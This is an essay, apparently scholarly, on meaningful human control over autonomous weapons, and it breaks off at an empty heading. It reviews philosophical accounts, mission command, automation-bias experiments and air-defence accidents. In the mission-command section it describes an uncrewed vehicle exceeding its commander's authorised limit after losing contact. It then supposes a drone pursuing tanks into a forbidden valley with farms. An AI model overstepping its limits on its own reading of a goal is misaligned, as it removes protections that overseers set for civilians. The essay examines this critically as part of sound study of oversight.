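Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving their vehicles. She can require all its sensors to agree before it fires. In an area with both tanks and heavy civilian vehicles, she can add a visual sensor. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she may have to switch the vibration sensor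 off.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks human control depends on the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square on the map and sends a weapon that can do this, each vehicle it destroys is a result of what the soldier wanted.

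This is also an answer to Sparrow. Wood denies that machines decide anything, since they only carry out processes that people have started. If he is right, there is no second decision-maker between the commander and the target, and Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers fails. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases someone will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows.

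The two philosophers are closer than this suggests. Wood's later article assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission. Sparrow worries mainly about machines that learn and form their own aims, and he thinks simpler autonomous weapons raise no new problem. They disagree more about what future machines could be than about who is responsible for a drone that searches for targets.

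Wood says that an officer who approves targets on a screen but defers to the software has "offloaded" her will to it and is not meaningfully controlling anything, even though she is in the loop. The drone's commander is outside the loop but may have more control, because the commander had to think through the mission before launch.

The main difficulty for Wood is that controlling a weapon does not mean controlling its effects. He claims that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun, though his use of it is grossly negligent, even criminal. He also concedes that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion.

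People standing where the bullets come down have little reason to care whether the shooter controls the gun. Roff and Moyes ask for control over attacks, and the ICRC wants users to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The blind shooter in the example can do neither. If control of the device were enough, a commander who sent a drone over a crowded city with almost no restrictions would also have meaningful control, as long as she understood the drone. Wood could reply that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a requirement of control doesn't have to. That reply is consistent, but a requirement that even the blind shooter meets would exclude very little.

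Wood's anti-tank example supports a better answer. The commander's limits also give her some control over the effects, because the weapon would be much more likely to hit a bulldozer if she sent it to a building site in the middle of the day. The man firing into the air has set no such limits. The two cases differ in how much each person controls what gets hit, which Wood's claim about control of the weapon leaves out.

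Limits of this kind are only as reliable as the information used to set them. The precaution about farmland would fail if a farmer harvested through the night. Limits set in advance also cannot reflect that a tank's crew has just decided to surrender.

### How much control is left?

Miller (2025) treats control as a matter of degree. A weapon that learns is harder to predict, and this can reduce a commander's control without ending it. Miller therefore thinks critics of such weapons should change their argument, accepting that some human control remains but arguing that it is too little to be morally acceptable.

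Miller would judge each case by whether the weapon can update itself during a mission, how far it travels, how much explosive it carries, how good its sensor data are and how close civilians live. A small drone that flies a few kilometres over trenches, in an area that civilians left long ago, could be acceptable even if it is somewhat unpredictable. He also considers what is at stake, such as whether a country is fighting for its survival, as Ukraine arguably is.

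These considerations matter for different reasons. Better sensor data and a ban on learning during the mission can increase the commander's control. A smaller warhead mostly reduces the damage when control fails. A threat to her country's survival does not increase her control, though it may justify accepting less of it.

Miller also argues that machines will probably never follow moral rules perfectly, because programmers cannot give them a concept such as innocence and have to use physical signs instead. His example is an instruction to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms that are not close to others. A wounded soldier with a rifle still on his shoulder would fit that description. Unlike Wood, Miller concludes that weapons with nobody in or on the loop should be prohibited, but he thinks some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive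 conditions.

He does not base this on a responsibility gap. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if its use leads to unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

### From control to command

Some military researchers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" implies a person who oversees the machine directly and can intervene. They say this kind of oversight wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt.

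Their model is "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. Many Western armies say they practise it. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves them to work out how. Subordinates should show "disciplined initiative", which means acting independently within the commander's intent.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. She tells it to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to her does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when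 she finally hears about it.

The vehicle's choice seems sensible, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But the vehicle went beyond what the commander had authorised because it calculated that doing so served her wider purpose. Wood's account depends on limits that stay fixed after launch, but this vehicle relaxes a limit when it loses contact.

The change would matter much more in an attack. Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop a column of tanks before it reaches a bridge, and confines the drone to one valley because the next valley has farms. The column turns into the next valley, and the enemy jams the radio. A drone that followed her purpose would go after the tanks, and the farmers would lose the protection the limit gave them.

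Mission command between people also relies on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot take part in this, but say a commander can have confidence in them instead. A lieutenant who exceeds his orders may have to justify himself to a court, but, as Sparrow pointed out, punishing a machine makes no sense. Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions always lead up to deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They hold the military unit as a whole accountable. That might be enough for an army, but the tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both the weapon and her own responsibility for it.

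Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to Devitt, who introduced it in 2023 with a stricter meaning. She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. Similarly, a commander would specify in advance which well-bounded actions a weapon may take in different situations. This is close to Wood's idea of limits set before launch. Under such a directive, the drone could pursue the tanks into the next valley only if the commander had already considered the farms and allowed it.

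## Can control be defined by what it is for?

A commander who confines her drone to one valley may want to spare the farmers in the next one, to obey the law, or to be able to defend her decision later. Most accounts of her control focus on her relation to the weapon more than on these aims. Other writers start with the aims, because they think nobody can say how a person should take part in an attack without knowing what the person is there to do.

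In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) applies this argument to policy. Most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons rely on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment. She argues that people can exercise such control in various ways, and that policymakers need to distinguish these before they can write workable rules. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she wants policymakers to state why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they seek and exactly what their policies govern.

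### Five purposes

Davidovic distinguishes five common purposes of human control over automated systems. The most familiar is safety and precision. A program might classify a man as a combatant because he seems to have a rocket launcher on his shoulder, and a person might see that it is a carpet. If safety is the purpose, only evidence about what works should decide what role the person has. Tests might show that it works best for a person to approve each target, to watch and be able to step in, or only to decide whether to deploy the weapon. For a ship's anti-missile gun, they might show that it is better to leave people out of individual shots, because the gun's usefulness depends on its speed.

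An army that mainly wants someone to bear responsibility has more freedom to choose who that is. It could be the officer who launches the weapon, the official who bought it or the engineer who designed it. Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary choice might be enough if it is clear. Under strict liability, the law could treat a system's owner as the one in control and hold the owner responsible for any malfunction, whoever was using it. Davidovic separates responsibility from accountability, which sometimes requires only that people can find out why a system chose one option over another. Software can sometimes provide that explanation even though it can't be held responsible.

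If the purpose of control is to protect dignity, the arrangement must be much stricter. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, and on most versions of this view a human must be the last link in the chain of events that leads to the death. Having a ministry official accept liability in advance does not meet this requirement, and neither does using the searching drone, however accurate it is.

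Control can also serve democracy and consent. Davidovic's example is a prisoner whose parole depends on a computer's risk score. Even if the score is precise and treats racial groups equally, the prisoner should be able to understand it well enough to challenge it, so some of the control belongs to the people the decision affects. This idea is hard to apply to the people a weapon targets, since they cannot appeal against a strike before it lands. It fits the citizens of the attacking country better, because they can debate which weapons their army may use.

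The last purpose is the stability of institutions. A company that runs self-driving cars might keep a back-up driver who doesn't make the cars safer, because pedestrians trust the cars more with someone at the wheel. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason. For weapons it looks like a bad one, since the public would be relying on a safeguard that does not protect anyone.

What a person needs to know also depends on the purpose of their control. Someone who is there for safety may only need to know how the system usually fails and when to distrust it. Someone who will take the blame needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief that the decision is right. Without one, they could plead ignorance. An officer trained only on the system's common mistakes might therefore prevent many wrongful strikes but still be the wrong person to put on trial for those that happen anyway.

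### Three roles for the human

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini called the requirement of meaningful human control "little more than an empty box", because even its supporters had not settled what it entailed. Their fuller account, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), specifies three roles that a human must play.

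The first role is "fail-safe actor", someone who stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human would easily avoid. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do may make a disastrous one in a situation where a soldier would not.

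The human must also be an "accountability attractor". International courts can generally convict someone of a war crime only if that person acted with intent or knowledge. If a weapon does something bizarre, its commander may be able to say truthfully that she neither wanted nor expected it. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to be involved closely enough that this defence seldom works. They reject making states pay for all the damage their weapons do to civilians instead, because compensation repairs a loss without condemning the wrong, as a criminal conviction would.

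As a "moral agency enactor", the human makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, so that a machine does not. This protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

These roles roughly match safety, responsibility and dignity on Davidovic's list. But she asks policymakers to identify their main purpose for control and design for it, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini count control as meaningful only if the human plays all three roles.

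Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think one arrangement can achieve this for every weapon. The Dutch government has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive for a weapon that looks for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified its launch may change while it is in the air. A rule against all autonomy would be too strict, since it would ban anti-missile systems such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which have raised little objection.

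They therefore vary the required control by weapon and setting, using five levels that they adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | As an exception, for targets people chose at the planning stage, or for people and occupied targets in places without civilians |
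| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets, and a human can stop it | As an exception, for purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement | Not allowed, unless limits on time and space are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

States would write the exceptions as if-then "bridge rules". The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a predictable setting, a human must supervise it and be able to override its choices. A weapon that loiters, learns or acts in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2. Any weapon that no bridge rule covers also stays at those levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions because a country acting alone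 can change its policy. The American directive already lets senior officials override its restrictions.

This scheme allows the ship's anti-missile gun but not the searching drone. It also restricts the officer who approves targets on a screen. Although she is in the loop, she works at level 3, so she could not lawfully do this job in a town full of civilians.

The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" its operator marked out. It cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe that the box contains a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini still exclude this mode because the missile makes the final choice. They point out that an earlier Brimstone, which could work only in this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.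 But they put a salvo aimed at one particular line of tanks at level 1, because the person who fires has already selected the whole line, even though each missile may pick its own tank.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the roles to software that only advises. They judge control by whether the human can perform those roles. A human always has the final say over such software, but may lack the time or information to catch its failures, which they call a "procedural façade of control".

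### Choosing a meaning by its job

Philosophers call the method behind these proposals conceptual engineering. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, describe it as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. A conceptual engineer asks what people should mean by a word, rather than what they already mean by it. In the version that Veluwenkamp and colleagues favour, the engineer first decides what job a concept should do in a given context, then chooses the "conception", a more precise version of the concept, that does the job best. For example, if the job of "marriage" is to give close relationships a special legal and social status, a conception that excludes same-sex couples does it badly.

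Veluwenkamp and colleagues apply the method to control over self-driving cars. Engineers have usually said that people control a system if they can physically intervene. By that standard, a driver using cruise control is in control even if they have no idea when to intervene. Nobody controls a fully autonomous car, so nobody seems responsible when it hits someone. The researchers take the purpose of "control" in this context to be helping people assign responsibility properly. They argue that tracking and tracing, the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed, serve this purpose better than the mere ability to intervene.

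Critics object that this approach changes the subject. Redefining "safe" as "popular", for example, would not help someone who wants to know whether a bridge is safe. Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply that people who discuss autonomous systems should be interested in control because of its connection to responsibility, so a conception that fits responsibility better is still on the subject. They accept that it would be the wrong conception for other questions, such as whether someone controls the movement of their own arm.

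This reply works only for people who want control for the sake of responsibility, and Davidovic's list shows that others want it for different reasons. For a diplomat who fears that weapons will go out of control, a definition designed to establish who is to blame does change the subject.

A definition of control also can't depart too far from ordinary usage. Veluwenkamp and colleagues hold that a person can have meaningful human control over a system without being able to causally intervene in it. Suppose an army appoints an officer who understands a weapon, shares the values its designers gave it and accepts the blame for what it does, but has no say in its design or use. The weapon's behaviour matches her reasons, but she looks more like a scapegoat than a controller. A defender could answer that tracking requires more than a match, because the weapon would have to behave differently if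 her reasons changed. That is a good answer, but it gives her influence over the weapon, which the minimal definition of control already requires.

Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, argues that how far people can redesign a concept depends on whether it is specific or generic. A specific concept serves a few well-defined functions in a particular context, and experts have often created it to do so. His examples include "meaningful human control" and Pettit's "freedom as non-domination". A generic concept, such as "freedom" or "control", serves many purposes in many contexts. Engineers talk about control when they want to keep a machine's output within bounds, political theorists when they discuss citizens and governments, and moral philosophers when they discuss responsibility.

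Van de Poel thinks people can redesign specific concepts but can hardly redesign generic ones, if at all. A generic concept has no single purpose against which to judge a new version. It is also tied to many other concepts, so a change to "control" would affect "responsibility", "autonomy" and "democracy". No philosopher can make everyone adopt a new meaning, and he doubts that anyone has the authority to try.

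Van de Poel illustrates the point with brain death. After the invention of the mechanical ventilator in the 1950s, doctors could keep a patient's heart beating after brain activity had stopped. A Harvard committee introduced "brain death" to help settle how to treat such patients and when surgeons could take organs for transplant. It did not try to redefine "death" or "life" in general, and he thinks this is why the new concept caught on. Diplomats could likewise define "meaningful human control" for a treaty without redefining "control" in general.

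The diplomats' task is harder than the comparison with brain death suggests. Van de Poel treats being specific as a matter of degree, and he argues that a concept is easier to redesign if its functions are few and clear. "Meaningful human control" over weapons has at least five possible functions, and they call for different arrangements. Governments would have to agree on which functions matter before they could choose the best definition. They do, however, have the authority to define a term in their own treaty, which no philosopher has over ordinary speech.

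### Justifying control and defining it

People who start from the purposes of control can end up claiming either that control is worth requiring because of what it achieves or that control is whatever achieves those things.

The first claim does not imply the second. A doctor may recommend exercise because it improves sleep, but "exercise" does not mean "whatever improves sleep", since taking a sleeping pill can also improve sleep and is not exercise.

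Suppose a treaty defines human control as whatever ensures lawful attacks, and a minister tells parliament that human control ensures lawful attacks. Her statement is true by definition, so no evidence from actual strikes could disprove it. If officers had approved every strike and many were unlawful, she could reply that the officers had not really been in control.

Under this definition, researchers can no longer test whether control keeps attacks lawful, but they can still discover the same facts by testing whether an officer's approval counts as control. However, the minister can no longer argue that officers should approve strikes because control keeps attacks lawful. The treaty would also add little, since it would tell armies to do whatever makes their attacks lawful, which the law already requires.

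The definition also gives strange results. A machine that never broke the law would be under human control even if no human had anything to do with it. An officer who deliberately bombed a hospital would not have controlled the attack, because it was unlawful, and could offer this as a defence at her trial. Wood avoids the second result because he holds that people who misuse their control still have it.

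A definition can include a purpose without this circularity if it refers to what something is meant to do, whether or not it succeeds. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is still a smoke alarm, because someone made it to detect smoke. Human control could similarly be defined as any human involvement meant to keep attacks lawful. Researchers could then test whether that involvement does keep attacks lawful. However, an officer who approves every target without looking would count as being in control if the army had put her there to keep attacks lawful.

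Amoroso and colleagues take a better approach by asking whether the human has the capacity and the conditions to catch failures. An examiner could test this by slipping false targets into an exercise and seeing whether the officer notices them. The exercise would not show how many wrongful strikes such officers prevent in a real war. The 2021 version of the theory is less careful because it requires rules which guarantee that the human "invariably" plays all three roles. Read literally, this would mean a single missed malfunction proves that control was not meaningful.

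Conceptual engineering does not have to be circular either, because a purpose can guide the choice of a definition without being part of it. The Harvard committee had organ transplants in mind when it defined brain death, but a doctor applies the definition by examining the patient, without considering whether anyone needs an organ. Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels work in the same way. Someone might choose level 3 because it should make attacks more lawful, but an inspector can check whether a human approves each target without knowing whether any attack was lawful.

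### A veto that stops helping

The difference between justifying control and defining it matters most when machines improve. Suppose an army uses software that proposes targets and strikes each one after 30 seconds unless an officer vetoes the strike. A strike is wrongful if it hits a person or object the law protects. The figures that follow are invented.

With the older software, five of every hundred proposed strikes would be wrongful if nobody intervened. The officer vetoes three of these, but the half-minute wait causes a new one because a civilian car pulls up beside the target. That leaves three wrongful strikes. The army then installs better software, which would make only two wrongful strikes per hundred by itself. Both mistakes are so subtle that the officer misses them, and the wait still causes one more, so the total is again three.

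| Wrongful strikes per hundred proposed targets (invented figures) | Machine alone | Prevented by the veto | Added by the wait | Machine with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Newer software | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who justified the veto because it reduced wrongful strikes was right about the older software and now has a reason to drop the veto or shorten the wait. Someone who defines control as whatever reduces wrongful strikes has to accept the odder conclusion that, if the engineers installed the new software on Monday night, the officer was in control on Monday but not on Tuesday, although she sits at the same screen and can still stop any strike. Under that definition, a rule requiring "human control" would even become a reason to remove her, since the machine makes fewer wrongful strikes without her.

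The influence-and-direction formula describes her situation more precisely. With either version of the software, she controls whether each strike goes ahead, because it happens only if she allows it. With the older version, she also had some control over the number of wrongful strikes, because the veto reduced it, as she wanted. With the newer version, the veto increases that number against her wishes, so she has no control over it.

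Each purpose has different implications for the veto. If the purpose is safety, the figures favour dropping the veto, but they count wrongful strikes, not deaths. Suppose that once in every thousand proposals the newer software mistakes a bus carrying 50 people for a military vehicle, and the officer always notices. In a thousand proposals, the machine alone would make 20 wrongful strikes, including the one on the bus. The veto would save the bus, but the wait would cause ten other wrongful strikes, for a total of 29. These totals still round to two and three per hundred. If every other wrongful strike kills one person, 69 people die without the veto and 29 die with it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's worry about rare and bizarre mistakes could therefore justify a veto that raises the overall error rate.

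Responsibility depends less on the figures. With a veto, a named person can explain why a strike went ahead, but the commander who switched the system on could also do that. The veto also does not guarantee a conviction, because an officer who could not have recognised a mistake had neither the intent nor the knowledge that a war crime requires, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for that mistake.

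Protecting dignity is a reason to keep the officer, and it probably requires giving her more than a veto. If she does nothing for half a minute, the strike the machine chose goes ahead, even if she has fainted. An army that wants a person to decide who dies would need her to approve each strike.

Democracy does not settle the matter, because citizens could reasonably choose either the lower error rate or the human veto, as long as the army told them the figures. Institutional stability would favour the veto while the public found it reassuring, but the public might stop finding it reassuring if the figures came out.

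### Are dignity and accountability effects?

Supporters of human control can reply that comparing error rates misses much of their case. As *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes, ethical critics object to handing lethal judgment to machines as well as to machines' mistakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats meaningful human control as a way to preserve responsibility, and adds that such control does not imply that human judgment is always better. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and base all three of the roles they give human control on duties, not consequences. They contrast this reasoning with arguments about outcomes, such as roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that future weapons might reduce the number of victims.

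If they are right, dignity may not be an effect of control, since an effect can fail to follow from the action meant to cause it. If a man promised to visit his aunt, he keeps the promise simply by visiting her. Similarly, if dignity requires a person to decide whether someone dies, the officer respects the victim's dignity by making that decision. Counting strikes could not show whether the decision respects dignity, so people can only argue about whether dignity really requires it.

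The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks an autonomous weapon that attacks an enemy fighter doesn't disrespect him, just as a lion doesn't disrespect the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this view reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A weapon that only matches targets to a profile cannot decide, as a soldier can, to spare an enemy who may lawfully be killed.

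Older weapons are a problem for this answer. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes artificial intelligence as the latest step in a long development, from artillery to strategic bombing, that has distanced those who use force from those who suffer it. A gunner who shells a position beyond the horizon does not decide whether to spare any particular soldier there. Anyone who thinks the searching drone violates dignity but artillery doesn't has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the gunner at least decides to attack the people he believes are there, while the drone's commander may not know whether anyone is in the valley.

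Accountability is partly a feature of the control arrangement itself, in which an officer makes a real choice and can explain it. It is also partly an effect, because it depends on whether anyone later investigates the strike, brings her to court or gives the victims' relatives an answer, which often may not happen. Researchers could test whether human control improves this later accountability by comparing how often wrongful strikes lead to an inquiry with and without an officer involved.

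The fail-safe role depends on its effects much more than Amoroso and Tamburrini's description suggests. An army has a duty to take precautions to protect civilians whatever the error rates are, but putting a human in the loop fulfils that duty only if the human prevents harm. With the newer software, and without the mistake about the bus, the same duty would count in favour of removing the veto.

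Those who would keep the officer for the sake of dignity must therefore accept one more wrongful strike in every hundred proposals. The people killed in that strike also have dignity, and would presumably prefer a machine that would not have killed them. The duty may still be real, since people sometimes have to keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. But most promises give way if keeping them would do enough harm. Someone who would keep the officer despite one extra wrongful strike in a hundred might not do so if there were twenty, so that person's view still depends on the error rates.

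## Does human control have the effects claimed for it?

The error rates in the officer's veto example were invented. To get real ones, researchers would have to use the same weapon against similar targets with and without a veto and count the wrongful strikes.

Most of the research tests smaller parts of the question. Psychologists test whether people notice when a machine gives them wrong advice, investigators reconstruct accidents in which a crew failed to stop a weapon, and survey researchers ask people whom they blame afterwards. The results mainly concern safety and responsibility, two of the purposes Davidovic lists. These require separate evidence, since an officer might catch no errors and still be the person everyone blames.

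### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A veto reduces errors only if the person rejects bad recommendations more readily than good ones. Automation bias makes this harder. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an early experiment on the problem with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of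 the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to defer to a machine. But changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as introduce one, so the rates at which participants changed their answers do not measure errors. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey.

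In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors on the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

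Those percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. So even the civilians usually resisted bad advice when they could check it.

Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but they also took the survey three years later than the civilians and came from one country's academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

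Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious drawback of letting people overrule machines. This figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. They also say that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

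People deferred much more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in turn, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol that marked enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had warned them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They chose again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

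The first experiment had 135 participants from a university sample, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

People who started out better than chance were bound to get worse by following random advice, so the drop in accuracy mainly reflects how much they deferred. If the robot had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same deference would have made them more accurate. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure.

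The cadets could check the advice against the picture, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and this difference may explain the results. An officer who approves targets in a few seconds, seeing only what the software shows her, may be more like Holbrook's participants. If so, an independent source of information could matter more than the power to approve or reject targets.

These experiments may overstate how well people would check a good machine, because the advice people received in them was wrong about half the time, and a useful weapon would err much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be especially likely to miss the rare, bizarre mistakes that Amoroso and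 Tamburrini want them to catch.

The experiments also prompted people to reconsider every answer, whereas the operator of a ship's anti-missile gun has to notice by herself that something is wrong and then intervene. Kahn and colleagues did not test for failures in which a person does nothing because no alarm has sounded.

### Air-defence crews and their machines

Armed forces have used automated air defences for decades, so accidents involving them provide evidence from real weapons and trained crews. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy both failed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

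Patriot crews were supposed to control these engagements. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, which discusses an Army review of the accidents, identifies "loss of effective control" as the main shortfall in human performance. Effective control meant that operators, not the automated system, made the final decision to shoot. The reviewers wanted the Army to re-examine how much expertise a crew needs.

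Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on such systems for decades and led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the accidents, writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense). If so, a badly trained crew may add very little to what the machine would do without it.

Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, two of which hit allied aircraft. That is a terrible record, but it cannot show how well the crews caught the system's mistakes, because it leaves out any case in which a crew noticed a mistake and held fire. It also cannot show what the Patriot would have done without a human operator.

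The human check seems to have caused an earlier disaster, in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and made a wrong one. A rule that gives people the final decision therefore exposes civilians to the crew's errors, even as it protects them from the machine's.

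Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) covers both cases and traces much of the trouble to decisions made long before the crews used the systems. Ding argues that procurement officials and contractors developed the software in ways that set its users up to fail. With the Patriot, there was a considerable disconnect between the contractors and the soldiers. This explanation is compatible with Hawley's, since a crew can be poorly trained on a poorly designed system. But it supports the case for control that covers a weapon's whole life, because operators can do little about a bad design while using the weapon.

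*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a report published with the group Drone Wars UK, catalogues automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems. It also analyses well-known failures, including the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Bode and Watts conclude that these features have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations where crews use force. Bode adds that such systems set problematic precedents for what counts as meaningful control.

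A study of failures can show that a human at the controls is not enough and suggest why, but it cannot show how often operators prevent disasters, because the ones they prevent rarely become well known.

### What the pilot contributes

People who want to keep humans in control of weapons often assume that humans are in control now. Ekelhof, whose research draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, questions this in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog. She describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

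Most of the important decisions come before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approve the target. The pilot receives a package that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the expected civilian harm, the weapons to use and the points to aim for. The pilot or crew loads the coordinates, the aircraft flies within range, and a computer suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves.

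The pilot typically does not see the compound and does no legal analysis. Whether the strike is lawful depends largely on the pilot's trust in the planners, the aircraft's computer and the bombs' guidance. Ekelhof concludes that control is "distributed" among many people, and sometimes technologies, at different stages of targeting. In her view, the relevant question may be how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot has meaningful human control.

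An autonomous weapon should be compared with what the pilot it would replace actually does. The pilot on this mission did not study the target or weigh the civilian harm, so replacing the pilot with a machine that flew to the same coordinates would remove little of the judgment that made the strike lawful or unlawful.

But Ekelhof's case supports the searching drone less than it may seem to, because somebody had examined that particular compound and it could not move. The drone's planners can approve a valley, an hour and a type of vehicle, but spreading control over many people does not help when none of them approves the attack on the individual lorry.

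The mission also illustrates only planned attacks. Ekelhof notes that pilots may play a very different role in attacks on targets that appear unexpectedly. Some receive just enough information to attack effectively, and may not know what type of target they are attacking. Her account shows who makes which decisions, but not how often such strikes go wrong.

### Where the combat figures run out

Armies now use software that proposes targets in combat, but Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how soldiers interact with it. They report that American forces relied heavily on one such program, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war against Iran. Their performance figures for it cover speed and staffing. Before that war, an Army unit of twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the invasion of Iraq.

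Those figures do not measure how many proposed targets were wrong or how many mistakes officers caught. To find out, researchers would need records of both the proposals officers rejected and the strikes they approved, and an independent way to establish what each target really was.

Even basic facts about human review can be disputed. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets that a program called Lavender suggested in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important decision was a general one about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and a study that only timed officers' checks would not measure it.

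### Measuring the human's share

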